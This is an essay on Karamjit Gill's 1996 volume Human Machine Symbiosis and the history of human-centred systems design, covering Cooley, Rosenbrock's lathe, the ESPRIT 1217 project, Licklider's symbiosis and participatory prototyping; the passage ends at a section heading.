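# Human Machine Symbiosis (1996): Karamjit S. Gill's volume on human-centred systems design

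## The workplace movements and factory experiments that led to the book

*Human Machine Symbiosis: The Foundations of Human-centred Systems Design* (Springer, 1996) collects eleven chapters on designing computer systems for people at work. Its editor, Karamjit S. Gill of the University of Brighton, had founded the journal *AI & Society* about ten years earlier. The contributors want computers to work with human skill and judgement instead of replacing them. They call a technology human-centred if it uses and develops the skill of the people who work with it. They use "human-machine symbiosis" to mean a working relationship in which the person keeps judgement and purpose and the machine supplies calculation.

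The book's ideas came from British, Scandinavian and German arguments in the 1970s about what was happening to skilled jobs, and from a few projects in the 1980s whose members tried to build a different kind of factory equipment.

### Taylorism in the design office

The engineer and trade unionist Mike Cooley argued in *Human Centred Systems* (1987), published in the first volume of Gill's journal, that Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management" had led to deskilling. Taylor's approach, which dates from the early 1900s, separates planning from doing. Managers study and time each job, settle on one best way to do it and tell the worker exactly what to do. Taylor held that any improvement the worker made on his instructions was "fatal to success". In Cooley's account, as the knowledge in a job moves into procedures or machines, the person doing it loses both skill and discretion. He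 wrote that over seventy years this had reached even toolmaking, among the most skilled work in a factory.

Designers gained from Taylorism at first, because it transferred the thinking from the shop floor to them. Cooley thought it naive to expect the process to stop there. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century pioneer of computing, had already observed that the division of labour works for mental as well as mechanical tasks, and computers made it possible to apply it to design. Employers want expensive equipment in constant use, so the people at the screens have to keep up with it, and once managers have split design work into routine steps, they can time those steps too.

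Cooley's main example was HARNESS, a computer-aided design (CAD) package for architects that treated a building as a communication route. Architects could produce different buildings by placing predetermined elements along the route on a screen, but they could not add elements of their own. Cooley compared it to a sophisticated Lego set. Architects from a local authority had told a British Computer Society meeting that colleagues who used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work, because employers assumed they had lost the ability to do it.

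That is second-hand testimony about employers' opinions, and Cooley did not present it as conclusive. He asked for research on whether CAD itself or the way firms used it caused the harm. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cited a 1973 conference paper for the claim that an engineer's design efficiency at a screen falls by 30–40% in the first hour and 70–80% in the second, which would make a full day of CAD almost useless. He did not explain how anyone had measured this.

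The more durable part of Cooley's argument concerns tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people show in skilled action and judgement but cannot fully state as rules. Engineers tend to see human decisions as a source of uncertainty and try to design systems that don't depend on them. Cooley replied that people are good at handling uncertainty, and that a system which leaves them room to do so will be more robust. He pictured expertise as a core of facts that a programmer can turn into rules, surrounded by heuristics, intuition and imagination that a programmer cannot or should not codify. On this view, a company that automates the core and discards the people loses the rest, and may not notice until something unusual happens.

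### Three movements

In *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial named after Cooley's best-known book, Gill (2016) named three origins for the human-centred tradition. The British one is the Lucas Plan of 1976. Shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, an aircraft component maker that was cutting jobs, drew up their own plan for the company, with products that people needed and that they had the skills to make. Cooley, the plan's chief architect, wrote of an "appalling gap" between what technology could provide for society and what it did provide, and of the waste of ordinary people's skill and ingenuity. "Socially useful production" became the name for the demand that workers' skills and technology be used for what society needs. The stewards were therefore asking what a firm should make as well as how its people should work, but much of the later writing on human-centred design addresses only how people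 should work.

In Scandinavia the movement was called democratic participation. Researchers there developed participatory design, in which the future users of a system share in the decisions about it. In *Scandinavian Design*, the Swedish researcher Pelle Ehn justified this politically as an extension of democracy to the workplace. He also gave it a philosophical basis, objecting to methods that reduce work to a purely formal description and drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of language games, in which words get their meaning from shared practice. On this view, a designer who only reads a specification of someone's job will miss much of what the job involves.

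The German movement for the humanisation of technology and work sought to improve the job itself by reducing strain, widening tasks and giving workers more say over how to carry them out. Gill credits the Lucas Plan as a catalyst for both the Scandinavian and the German efforts. It is doubtful that the Plan started them, since research on industrial democracy and humane working life was already under way in Europe by the late 1960s. It seems more likely that people in several countries reacted to similar changes in their factories and made contact afterwards.

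### The lathe at UMIST

Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST), reached similar views through his own software. From about 1968 he and his colleagues had been writing a program for designing control systems. As Cooley describes it, the displays let a designer judge a system's stability, speed of response and sensitivity to disturbances, and suggested what to change if the result was poor. The designer still produced the design. Rosenbrock saw that the profession could instead codify what designers knew into a sequence of simple choices that a less experienced person could make, but he called that "a loss of nerve".

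In the early 1980s Rosenbrock applied the question to machine tools. On a numerically controlled lathe, a program steers the cutting tool. Often a specialist writes that program in an office, which leaves the turner at the machine to load the metal and watch. Rosenbrock's team, which included engineers and social scientists, worked on a computer-controlled lathe that would leave a skilled operator in charge. He edited a book about the project, *Designing Human-centred Technology* (1989). The publisher's description explains the aim through Heidegger's distinction between tools that support skills and machines that replace them. Scientific knowledge was meant to assist practical knowledge, and both sides were meant to learn from the design process.

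Rosenbrock let outsiders comment in the same book. One of them, the Norwegian researcher Håkon Finne, arrived in June 1982 for half a year as a participant observer. He wanted to study how engineers' knowledge and habits shape the skill and control that a machine leaves to its user, and he knew of only two projects in Europe where people discussed this openly. In the abstract of his chapter, *(How) Can Technology be Redirected?* (1989), Finne writes that he still has "no definite answer" to whether anyone can really redirect technology. One of his notes gives some support to the project's premise. A large public research effort in Norway tried to establish the best cutting data for four big firms but only partly succeeded, because the data turned out to depend on local conditions. Where that holds, a turner who knows the machine and the material has knowledge that a central database lacks.

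Chatterton (1989), who wrote *A Works Director's View*, had spent sixteen years in senior management at a medium-sized electrical engineering company in Manchester. He writes in his abstract that the firm had done much better than British manufacturing as a whole, and that its people were the one element that stayed stable, committed and flexible throughout. This is a manager's endorsement of the outlook rather than a test of the lathe, and neither abstract gives a cutting time, a scrap rate or a comparison with an ordinary machine.

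Rosenbrock warned that trying out designs with workers would be difficult, as Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett (1988) report in *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work*. A laboratory leaves out pay systems and the real pressure of work. The workers may know too little about the specifications to argue with the engineers. They are also likely to perform differently because someone is studying them, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. A design that suits one operator or style of management may not suit another.

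### From Brighton to *AI & Society*

Gill came across Cooley's *Architect or Bee?* at a summer school at the University of Sussex in 1981. In the early 1980s he directed a multimedia project in Brighton, the Computer Aided Animated Arts Theatre, and built on it to set up the SEAKE Centre (Social and Educational Applications of Knowledge Engineering). The centre's 1983 conference, chaired by the philosopher Michael Dummett, brought together many of the people who later sat on the journal's boards. Its proceedings became the 1986 book *Artificial Intelligence for Society*.

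Gill spent 1985–86 on sabbatical at the Greater London Enterprise Board (GLEB), where Cooley was by then executive director. London's Labour administration had brought Cooley in to run the board's technology division, and he had set up Technology Networks that linked universities, trade unions and community groups. One of the board's software projects was a medical expert system for general practitioners. Its designers wanted it to show doctors the assumptions in the database and to present several treatment options to doctor and patient, so that the two would have to discuss them.

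Through Cooley, Gill met Rosenbrock, Felix Rauner, Lauge Rasmussen and Martin Corbett. Cooley also sponsored a research trip to the United States, where Gill met Joseph Weizenbaum, Marvin Minsky, Hubert Dreyfus and Terry Winograd. The idea for a journal called *Knowledge and Society* took shape on that trip, during a seminar at MIT. Springer was the publisher that responded, and its London managing director, Jamie Cameron, proposed the title *AI & Society*. Cooley's phrase "human-centred systems" went into the subtitle.

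The journal's first issue came out in 1987, although Gill dates the launch to July 1986. The issue is dated July 1987, Cooley's article in that volume has a 1987 copyright line, and the second volume opened in January 1988. July 1986 may be when the publisher took the journal on, or Gill may have misremembered the date thirty years later.

### ESPRIT 1217

GLEB was also the prime contractor for ESPRIT project 1217 (1199), the most ambitious attempt to put the idea into a factory. ESPRIT was the European Community's research programme in information technology. The project concerned computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), which links design, planning and production through shared computer systems, and Cooley called its goal the world's first human-centred CIM system. Nine partners in three countries took part, with £3.8 million of European support over three years. Danish teams worked on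 design software, German partners on production planning and British partners on the control of manufacturing.

Rauner and his two co-authors, a Dane and a Briton, set out the method. Engineers usually design the technical system first and think about people when they install it, which leaves workers with what German researchers call *Restarbeit*, the tasks that nobody managed to automate. The project team was to consider the technical system and the people together from the start. To help, it had a list of six dimensions of work, written scenarios of a possible future workshop, and users taking part in the design. The team could grade a workplace on each dimension from 5 (most restrictive) to 0 (most flexible).

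| Dimension | Grade 5 | Grade 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Time structure | The work rhythm and schedule bind the worker | The workshop organises its own time and joins in production planning |
| Space for movement | The worker stays in one place | The worker moves freely on the shop floor and beyond |
| Social relations | The job requires no contact with others | Colleagues cooperate as equals, with plenty of informal contact |
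| Responsibility and control | A higher department controls everything through the technology | The work group largely controls itself |
| Qualification | The job needs only sensory and motor abilities | Workers plan and carry out complex tasks |
| Stress control | The technology sets the pressure from outside | Workers take a full part in decisions about pressure |

Grade 0 describes a decentralised workshop of "production islands", groups of workers who run their own part of production. Rauner and colleagues thought qualification the best single indicator, since a job that leaves people room to learn usually leaves them room in other respects too. Because people differ, they wanted workers to be able to adjust the dimensions themselves instead of all being given one ideal job. They accepted that users disagree with each other and that their interests may conflict with the designers'. They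 advised involving users for years instead of calling one or two meetings, discussing the whole idea with them early, and keeping the plan open to change.

According to the official summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the team built a prototype for firms that make small and medium-sized batches. It ran on personal computers over a factory-wide network and used existing software wherever possible. There were three demonstrations:

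- At the Rolls-Royce plant in Leavesden, the team showed a turning cell with machine tools, overhead gantries for handling the workpieces and a cell controller.
- At the Selectro factory near Portsmouth, the cable company BICC applied human-centred principles to a small cell making electrical connectors.
- On the campus of the University of Bremen, the partners showed software for basic scheduling on the shop floor.

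The Danish-led design work produced the most distinctive piece, a sketching module, which the partners also showed in Bremen. People could sketch a part by hand, discuss and settle the sketch, and then send the data to a CAD system. Badham (1991), in *Human-centred CIM*, praised the approach as a radical alternative to Taylorist automation. Badham also thought that work on factory production and planning tools needed extending to the interface between design and manufacturing, and the sketching module was at least a start on this.

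According to the summary, the demonstrations "proved" the flexibility and robustness of the human-centred approach, and the partners found areas where human skill can be more effective than conventional automation, but it gives no figures for either claim. The working cell at Leavesden is good evidence that the components fit together and that people can plan and program at the machine. But nobody reports running a conventional cell beside it on the same parts, so it cannot show that the human-centred cell produced more, wasted less or kept its workers' skills sharper. The grading scheme could have allowed a comparison of each workplace before and after, but the summary gives no scores.

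According to the same summary, firms installing such a system for the first time need significant changes in organisation, culture, training and finance. So if a reorganised cell did better, the cause might be the reorganisation and not the software. Rauner and colleagues would probably have answered that the two belong together, which is reasonable, but a firm would then have to judge the price of the whole package, which the summary does not give.

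Murphy (1989) wrote *The ESPRIT Project*, his chapter for Rosenbrock's book, at the start of the project's last year, too early for final results. According to CORDIS, six partners, including Rolls-Royce and BICC, expected to market products and services from the work during 1990. It is hard to establish whether they sold any. The clearest later trace is a business book by Ainger, Kaura and Ennals (1995). Andrew Ainger had co-written a paper with Murphy for an ESPRIT conference in 1987, and by 1995 he was at Human Centred Systems Ltd. The publisher's description of the book mentions experience from British and European collaborative programmes, but it gives no sales figures and does not connect the company's products to project 1217.

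### The European programme on anthropocentric systems

Researchers from the national movements came together on a larger scale in the Commission's work on anthropocentric production systems. Gill places this programme in the 1990s, but according to its own reports, it ran from 1989 to 1992. It was part of FAST, the Commission's forecasting programme for science and technology, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia helped pay for it. In their preface to *Technological preconditions for skilled production work in computer integrated manufacturing* by Hirsch-Kreinsen, Köhler and colleagues (1990), Tony Charles and Werner Wobbe of FAST defined an anthropocentric system as advanced manufacturing that makes the best use of skilled people, collaborative organisation and technology adapted to both. They asked researchers to agree only on this definition. Each country had its own research tradition,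 and Charles and Wobbe saw this variety as a strength because they rejected the idea of "one best way" to manage technical change.

Four networks did the research, one each on national conditions, technical recommendations, case studies and production cultures. Rauner co-led the production cultures network, and Paul Kidd, who had contributed to Rosenbrock's book on the lathe, ran the technical one. One purpose of the study was to persuade ESPRIT to adopt a human-centric approach to computing in manufacturing across Europe, according to *FAST*, a page on the study from Kidd's consultancy, Cheshire Henbury.

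The argument had changed by the time it reached Brussels. The Lucas stewards had asked what society needed, whereas Charles and Wobbe started from the fact that European industry had fallen behind the United States and Japan, and offered human skill as the way to catch up. This gave the idea a much wider audience but made the case for it depend on skilled work being good for business.

Hirsch-Kreinsen and colleagues studied computer-integrated manufacturing in West German metalworking. They found that it was spreading more slowly than its advocates had predicted because of cost, risk and trouble connecting the parts. Three ways of organising the shop floor existed side by side: a computerised Taylorism, a split between skilled and unskilled jobs, and skilled group work. Equipment could help or hinder skilled work but did not decide the outcome, which counts against the stronger versions of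 the deskilling thesis. They thought that practical experience and the opinion of many experts supported skilled group work, both for efficiency and for keeping up the supply of skilled labour. A growing number of firms were taking first steps towards it, but it was still not the mainstream.

Machine-tool makers seem to have changed less. Corbett, who had worked on both the UMIST lathe and the ESPRIT project, later surveyed producers of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, Germany and Japan. In *The Development of user-centered advanced manufacturing technology* (1996), published in the same year as Gill's book, he asked in the subtitle whether user-centred technology was a new design practice or new marketing rhetoric. He found that the producers served different customers but shared much the same "essentially technocentric" views of what was optimal.

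## What the book means by human-machine symbiosis

*Human Machine Symbiosis* runs to 480 pages. The first five chapters deal mainly with ideas and the other six with methods and practice.

| Chapter | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karamjit S. Gill | The Foundations of Human-centred Systems |
| 2 | Mike Cooley | On Human-Machine Symbiosis |
| 3 | Satinder Gill | Rosenbrock's Account of Causality and Purpose |
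| 4 | Eunice McCarthy | Culture, Mind and Technology: Making a Difference |
| 5 | Lars Qvortrup | The Social Construction of Human-centredness |
| 6 | Lauge Rasmussen | Human-centred Methods of Social and Technical Design |
| 7 | Siv Friis | Information Systems Design: a User-Involved Perspective |
| 8 | Satinder P. Gill | Designing for Knowledge Transfer |
| 9 | Felix Schmid | Designing Practice-Based Learning Environments |
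| 10 | Francisco Garibaldo | Workplace Innovations: the Making of a Human-centred Industrial Culture |
| 11 | David Smith | Meanwhile, Out in the Real World: Developing a Commercial Human-centred Software Application |

### Gill's case against "one best way"

In *Human Machine Symbiosis*, Gill (1996) starts from the worry that engineers are building more and more human intelligence into machines, and that people are in danger of becoming more like machines themselves. Gill prefers to ask what we can do, what we should do, and what other ways there are of doing it, rather than join others in debating when machines would surpass and replace us.

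He blames a "mechanistic" paradigm, which he sums up in three phrases. "One best way" is Taylor's belief that each task has a single optimal method. The "sameness of science" is the belief that science and technology would be the same whoever developed them. The "dream of the exact language" is the hope of unambiguously writing down everything that matters in a practice.

These beliefs support each other. If workers' knowledge can be put into exact statements, an expert can collect it all and work out the best method. If science is the same everywhere, that method will also work in other factories. There is then no reason to keep the turner's own way of working. To argue against this, Gill needs cases like the Norwegian attempt to set cutting data centrally, which local conditions partly defeated.

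Cooley had attacked the same beliefs in 1987. He wrote that engineers call a system scientific only if it is predictable, repeatable and mathematically measurable, and that this standard tends to exclude judgement, intuition and a sense of feel. He also asked why cultures that produce different music, literature and languages should not produce different technologies. He thought one might call the prevailing manufacturing technology "American Technology", and he wanted the ESPRIT project to design a technology for Europe's skilled workers and its small and medium-sized firms.

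In his opening chapter, Gill accepts science but wants the human-centred tradition to "moderate" it with a concern for human purpose, diversity, participation, equality and ecology. He objects to the mechanistic paradigm partly on grounds of justice, because workers whose skill has been transferred to a machine lose a say in the work. He also thinks the paradigm fails in practice, and holds it responsible for environmental risk, the brittleness of industrial and political orthodoxies, and a growing dependence on technological systems. A firm that has moved all its skill into a system has to rely on the system's designers having foreseen everything.

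The complaint about justice could stand even if the automated factory performed better, but the claim that it is brittle is factual, and establishing it would require comparing factories. The diagnosis also seems too broad, because cheap fuel and weak regulation damage the environment too, and would continue to do so even if every engineer gave up the idea of one best way.

### One cut, programmed two ways

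Part programming means telling a numerically controlled machine tool how to move to make a particular part. Cooley's comparison of two ways of doing this is the clearest illustration of what he wanted from a symbiotic system.

In an invented example, a turner has to reduce the first 60 mm of a steel bar from 50 mm to 40 mm in diameter, leaving a square shoulder. On an ordinary lathe, the turner might take two heavy cuts and then a light finishing cut, deciding along the way how deep and how fast to cut.

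In symbolic part programming, the programmer decides how to machine the part and then describes the tool's motion in code. To form a shoulder on a bar, for example, the programmer defines a line, L1, parallel to the bar's axis and 20 mm from it, and a second line, L2, which crosses L1 at a right angle 60 mm from the end. One command sends the tool along L1 as far as L2, and another sends it outwards along L2. Further commands cover the heavy cuts. The programmer has to build every motion from the language's limited vocabulary. A computer converts the commands into a control tape, which the lathe follows.

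In a 1975 doctoral thesis at MIT, an engineer named Gossard described analogic part programming, which does not require the code. The machinist watches a moving display of the whole working area, including the bar, the fixture that holds it and the cutting tool. Using a crank or joystick, the machinist brings the tool up to the bar on the screen, checks its position on a precise read-out and makes the cut. The computer records the motion for the lathe to repeat. Cooley called this "Part Programming by doing".

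Both methods need someone who knows how to cut steel. With symbolic programming, that person also has to translate the knowledge into code, so firms tend to give the job to an office programmer. Cooley cited a 1979 report in the trade magazine *American Machinist* that the ideal worker for such equipment had a mental age of twelve. Analogic programming lets machinists work much as they already think, with hand and eye, without first learning a programming language.

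The contrast has two problems. A firm can use code without moving the programming to an office, since a turner can learn the language and use a keyboard beside the lathe. And the display Cooley described is visual, so a turner who judges a cut partly by its sound and vibration gets neither until the real lathe is running.

A bigger problem is that the firm owns the recording once the machinist has made it. The lathe can repeat the cut on the next five hundred bars, no matter who loads them. A manager could use analogic programming to record skilled workers' motions and then dismiss the workers. Cooley instead expected that firms would have to maintain and develop the skill of the people working alongside the system. He was probably right about small batches, because new parts keep arriving and somebody has to program each one, but probably wrong about long runs of a single part.

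Cooley wanted tools that support a person's skill instead of machines that "objectivise" the person's knowledge, that is, turn it into a thing that exists apart from them. A recorded cut supports the turner's skill but also stores the turner's knowledge apart from them. So whether the lathe is a tool or a machine in Cooley's sense depends on what the firm makes and how it treats its turners, as well as on the design of the controls.

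Cooley reported that large corporations and funding bodies had shown no enthusiasm for the method, and he thought their reasons were entirely political. He may have been partly right, but he did not rule out practical reasons. For example, a line of code is easier to correct than a recorded movement, and a curve that an equation describes exactly is hard to trace by hand.

### Licklider's symbiosis and Cooley's objection

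The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already applied the term "symbiosis" to computing in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took it from biology, where it describes two unlike organisms living in close association. His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, while the insect cannot eat without the tree. He wanted computers to help people work out what a problem was, but the computers of 1960 could help only after someone had formulated it completely.

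Licklider took part of his evidence from a record he tried to keep of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, after which he needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it involved.

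So he proposed dividing the work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the rare situations that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot the graphs and do the rest of the routine work between decisions.

Cooley objected to the view that people, who are slow, inconsistent and creative, complement computers, which are fast, consistent and uncreative. To act on that view, an engineer has to divide design into creative and non-creative parts and give the non-creative parts to the machine. Cooley called this a Taylorist notion, the equivalent in design of separating hand and brain in manual work. Designers go back and forth between figures and judgements, in proportions that vary with the thing they are designing, and nobody can specify in advance when the creative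 element has to come in.

The comparison with Taylor may be unfair to Licklider. He did call his diary a time-and-motion analysis, which was Taylor's method. But Taylor took planning away from workers, whereas Licklider's scientist does the planning and leaves the computer to carry it out. The scheme has no manager. Licklider also expected that in many operations the contributions of person and computer would be difficult to separate.

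Cooley's remaining objection is that people may learn to judge well by doing the routine work. Licklider thought plotting his graphs by hand only delayed him, but someone who has plotted a few hundred graphs may notice an odd point that a newcomer would miss. Neither man offered evidence on whether routine work improves judgment, and the answer probably differs from one task to another.

Cooley's own position is less clear. His chapter "On Human-Machine Symbiosis" appeared again in 2008 with a different list of references, so its text may not match the 1996 version. In the 2008 abstract he describes a symbiotic relation in which the human being handles "the qualitative subjective judgements" and the machine "the quantitative elements", which looks very much like the division he had called Taylorist. He had already approved of a similar division in the 1987 article. A few pages after criticising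 Licklider, he reported with approval Rosenbrock's view that computers excel at analysis and numerical computation while the human mind excels at recognising patterns and making intuitive leaps.

### Who controls the combination

The best reply on Cooley's behalf is that he objected to fixing in advance how calculation and judgement fit together, not to letting a computer calculate. In a symbiotic system, the person decides when to ask for a calculation, what to do with the result and when to stop. Cooley said something close to this when he wrote that "much freedom must be left to the designer".

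This reply separates his good examples from his bad ones quite well. With Rosenbrock's program for designing control systems, an engineer tries a design, looks at the computed displays, changes something and tries again, as often as seems useful. With HARNESS, the architects' package that Cooley compared to Lego, the person can choose only from elements that somebody else has put on the menu. A division of labour by type of task would treat the two as the same, because in both the computer calculates and the person chooses, but they differ in who controls the combination.

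The reply is weaker when a person has formal control but cannot use it. Cooley's union had found design jobs in which the computer forced designers to make decisions far faster than anyone could sustain for long. A designer in that position is free to reject any result but has no time to consider doing so.

Calculations also depend on judgements. Somebody decided that Rosenbrock's displays should show stability and speed of response, and Rosenbrock had to re-examine the underlying mathematics to make them useful. The designer who reads the displays decides what to do next but did not choose what to measure. If the designer cannot tell how the computer reached a figure, control over how to use it is worth much less.

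If the reply holds for Cooley, it also holds for most of Licklider's account, in which the scientist also guides "the general line of thought" and judges what the computer contributes. In Licklider's 1960 paper, people set the goals, and the computer has a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant. This is hard to reconcile with the reading in *Neo-Symbiosis* (2008), a chapter that treats Licklider's partnership as one between equals and proposes an updated version that puts the human above the computer.

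One of two differences between Licklider and the human-centred tradition is how long the arrangement should last. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, people set the goals "at least in the early years", and Licklider was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He expected people to keep judgement for as long as they were better at it, while Cooley and Gill want people to keep it regardless.

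Licklider and Cooley also had different people in mind. Licklider was thinking of a scientist, or a commander directing a battle, who already has authority over the work. Cooley was thinking of an employee, whose employer buys the computer and can change the job. The employee has to get control over the combination of person and machine from the employer, and software cannot guarantee that the employer will grant it.

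### Rosenbrock on causes and purposes

Rosenbrock thought the trouble had a deeper cause than management. Satinder Gill compiled the book's third chapter from three of Rosenbrock's works, published between 1990 and 1993, and added introductory remarks. In a related article, *Science, technology and purpose* (1992), Rosenbrock traced many of the unattractive features of modern technology to a view that has dominated science for nearly four hundred years. It holds that everything in nature, including people, works by causes and without purpose. People are therefore machines, and an engineer who compares them with other machines finds them slow and unreliable, so replacing them seems sensible.

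He answered that science does not require this starting point, because nature can also be described in terms of purpose. A standard result in mechanics shows how. A particle of mass m moves along a line with position x, velocity v and acceleration a. Its kinetic energy is T = ½mv² and its potential energy is V(x). Newton's law describes the motion in terms of causes. At each instant the force, −V′(x), produces the acceleration, so ma = −V′(x).

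The alternative is to fix where the particle is at the start and at the end, and to ask which path it takes in between. For each conceivable path, calculate a quantity called the action:

S = ∫(T − V) dt

The particle takes the path that makes S stationary, which means that a tiny change to the path makes no difference to S to first order. To see what this implies, change the path from x(t) to x(t) + εh(t), where ε is a very small number and h is any smooth function that is zero at both ends. To first order in ε, the action changes by

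ε ∫(mv h′ − V′(x) h) dt

Integrating the first term by parts, and using the fact that h vanishes at both ends, turns this into

−ε ∫(ma + V′(x)) h dt

This has to be zero for every possible h, so ma + V′(x) must be zero throughout, which is Newton's law again. Starting from a present force therefore gives the same motion as starting from a fixed end.

Rosenbrock was therefore justified in saying that physics permits a description in terms of ends. Physics does not support the argument that science has shown purpose to be an illusion and that engineers should design accordingly. But if the two descriptions predict the same motion, no experiment on the motion can favour the purposive one either.

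It is also purpose only in a weak sense, because the physicist chooses the end point and reaching it makes no difference to the particle. The action doesn't have to be a minimum, so it would be wrong to think of nature as economising. This simple form also leaves out friction, which is most of what happens when a tool cuts steel.

It is hard to draw any conclusion about design from this. The same mathematics describes the moving parts of a lathe that keeps its operator and of one that makes the operator redundant. If everything in nature has purposes, then having them does not set the operator apart. The conclusion that engineers should protect the operator's purposes also requires the moral premise that human purposes matter more than a lathe's. Someone who believes that people are entirely causal systems can accept that premise too. They can also directly reject the argument for replacing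 people, since even if people are machines, it doesn't follow that they are bad ones.

Rosenbrock's chapter may have been criticizing more than factory design. Its notes cite *Human Guinea Pigs*, Pappworth's 1967 book on medical experiments, and two books on Nazi crimes, alongside histories of mechanics and of Taylorism. This suggests that he worried about what people do to each other once they see human beings as mechanisms. The worry is plausible as a warning about attitudes, and it doesn't depend on the action principle.

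### The Lushai Hills effect

Rosenbrock's other contribution affects designers more directly. In a 1979 conference paper, "The redirection of technology", he coined the term "Lushai Hills effect" for the way early choices close off alternatives. Cooley took up the term in 1987, warning that engineers who don't examine the range of options may lose some of them for good.

Part programming shows how this could happen. Suppose most firms buy lathes that run on code. Machine makers then improve the coding languages, colleges teach them, and firms stop training turners to plan their own cuts. Ten years later a manager compares the two methods and finds coding faster, cheaper and better supported. The comparison is accurate, but coding has had ten years of investment and the turners' method almost none. Economists call this path dependence.

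If that is right, a technology's success in the market is poor evidence that it was the best available. Designers therefore have a reason to try alternatives early, while that is still easy. Cooley quoted a similar warning from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, that human criticism of machines may have no effect "until long after it is relevant".

However, the argument does not show that the neglected option was any good. Most abandoned designs probably deserved to be abandoned, and without a trial nobody can tell which ones did not. Neglected options are also not always closed off permanently. In West German metalworking, Hirsch-Kreinsen and his colleagues still found skilled group work alongside computerised Taylorism in 1990, decades after numerical control arrived.

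### Culture and the human self

The book's two remaining theoretical chapters are McCarthy's, on culture, mind and technology, and Qvortrup's, on the social construction of human-centredness. People around Gill were already considering culture in their practical work. Cooley described an interactive video disc project at the Greater London Enterprise Board whose designers wanted to build on the knowledge and culture of ethnic minorities instead of giving them a series of "commands".

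Qvortrup set out his doubts in a separate article, *Scandinavian human-centred systems design* (1996). For two hundred years European philosophy had put a sovereign human self at the centre, and researchers in several fields were now questioning that idea. He thought this challenged both theories behind human-centred computing in Scandinavia. One was participatory design, and the other treated the computer as a medium for communication between people, which in his view reduced it to something rather passive. He concluded that researchers needed new concepts, and he discussed what this would mean for human-centredness as a design strategy.

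Qvortrup's challenge also applies to the definition of symbiosis, because the best reply on Cooley's behalf assumed that a person controls how judgement and calculation combine. Qvortrup cites Marvin Minsky (*The Society of Mind*) and Daniel Dennett (*Consciousness Explained*), who both deny that the mind has a single central controller. If they are right, "the person keeps judgement" is less precise than it sounds, and a computer that someone uses all day may become part of how that person judges.

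This probably does not undermine the practical side of human-centred design. A turner does not need a unified self to stop a lathe, change a cut or reject a program, and an observer can check whether the turner can do these things. But a designer who wants to leave judgement with the person would do better to specify actions like these than to rely on a general idea of the human at the centre.

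## The book's design methods and case studies

If skilled people cannot write down much of what they know, an engineer can't design for them by asking for a list of requirements. Researchers in the human-centred tradition instead tried letting users build the system, judging the job together with the software, and paying attention to how people learn from each other at work.

### Users who build the prototype

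In a conventional office project of the 1980s, an analyst interviewed the staff and wrote a requirements specification, a document listing what the system had to do. Programmers built the system from this document, and the staff might not use it until it was almost finished. Flensburg (1985), in *Two Research Methodologies for Studying User Development of Data Systems*, objected that office work follows tacit rules as well as explicit ones, and that this process cannot take the tacit ones into account. A clerk may know, for instance, that one builder always forgets to enclose a drawing and that a phone call is quicker than returning the form. Hardly anyone would think to mention this in an interview. Flensburg proposed involving users as closely as possible, and in the extreme case having them develop the system themselves.

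Siv Friis, who like Flensburg worked at Lund University in Sweden, made user development into a method. In a case study she published in 1987, the future users designed prototypes that served as the requirements specification. She later called her approach PROTEVS, short for "prototyping for evolutionary system design", and set it out in *The PROTEVS approach* (1995), a year before her chapter in Gill's book. She recommends that future users design their own prototypes, and that these serve both as the specification and as solutions for changing the workplace. She also describes a "local design shop" where this work can take place.

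An invented example shows how one prototype can be used both to record what an office needs and to propose a change in who makes decisions. Three clerks in a council planning office build a simple register for building applications and test it on a dozen old cases. They get stuck on a case where the builder's drawings are missing, so they add a field for phone calls. Once the register can handle all twelve cases, it records what the office needs, including things the clerks would not have thought to tell an analyst. The clerks then change it so that whoever takes the call can approve a simple case, which at present only the head of section may do. The office can try this new arrangement before anyone pays for a finished system.

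Prototyping alone doesn't give users this role. According to *Supporting Active User Involvement in Prototyping*, "prototyping" had become a buzzword, and designers could use the technique without actively involving users. For example, a supplier can build a prototype, show it to the clerks and ask if they like it. The paper proposes closely linking prototype building to early trials in situations like those of future use. Friis gave users more control by having them do the designing.

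A prototype is a poor specification for anything its users don't encounter while trying it out. The clerks will not learn from trying it on twelve old cases what happens when two of them change the same record at once, or who should be able to read an applicant's private details. Professional developers still have to settle such questions, and some of their answers will affect how the clerks work.

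### PROTEVS in two workplaces

Friis tried the method between 1989 and 1991 in a local government administration and at a pharmaceutical manufacturer. Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar (1992) followed up both trials in *Participatory Design Projects*, a retrospective study of ten projects. Friis told them that users had moved out of their usual passive role and analysed, designed and evaluated systems, while the computer specialists had become more like teachers and consultants.

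The change was incomplete. The researchers were also the technical experts for the prototyping, and at times they slipped back into behaving like ordinary system developers. Friis wrote that it seemed "extra difficult to let go of the reins". One user complained to the researchers that "you do what you think is right for us and the project", and added that users could hardly dispute an expert's decisions.

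This is a serious problem for PROTEVS, because the case for it depends on the prototype reflecting what the users know. If the expert makes the important choices, the prototype reflects the expert's idea of the job instead. Such a prototype may even be harder to challenge than an analyst's document, because the users appear to have designed it themselves.

When the project ended, the users lost access to the researchers' equipment and could no longer make prototypes. Friis reported that in most of the research projects the traditional organisation of work returned as soon as the research stopped. A method for evolutionary design can achieve little if development stops when the research funding ends. An employer could have replaced the equipment by buying a few computers, but staff would also have needed time to use them and some authority to act on the results.

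### Judging the job along with the software

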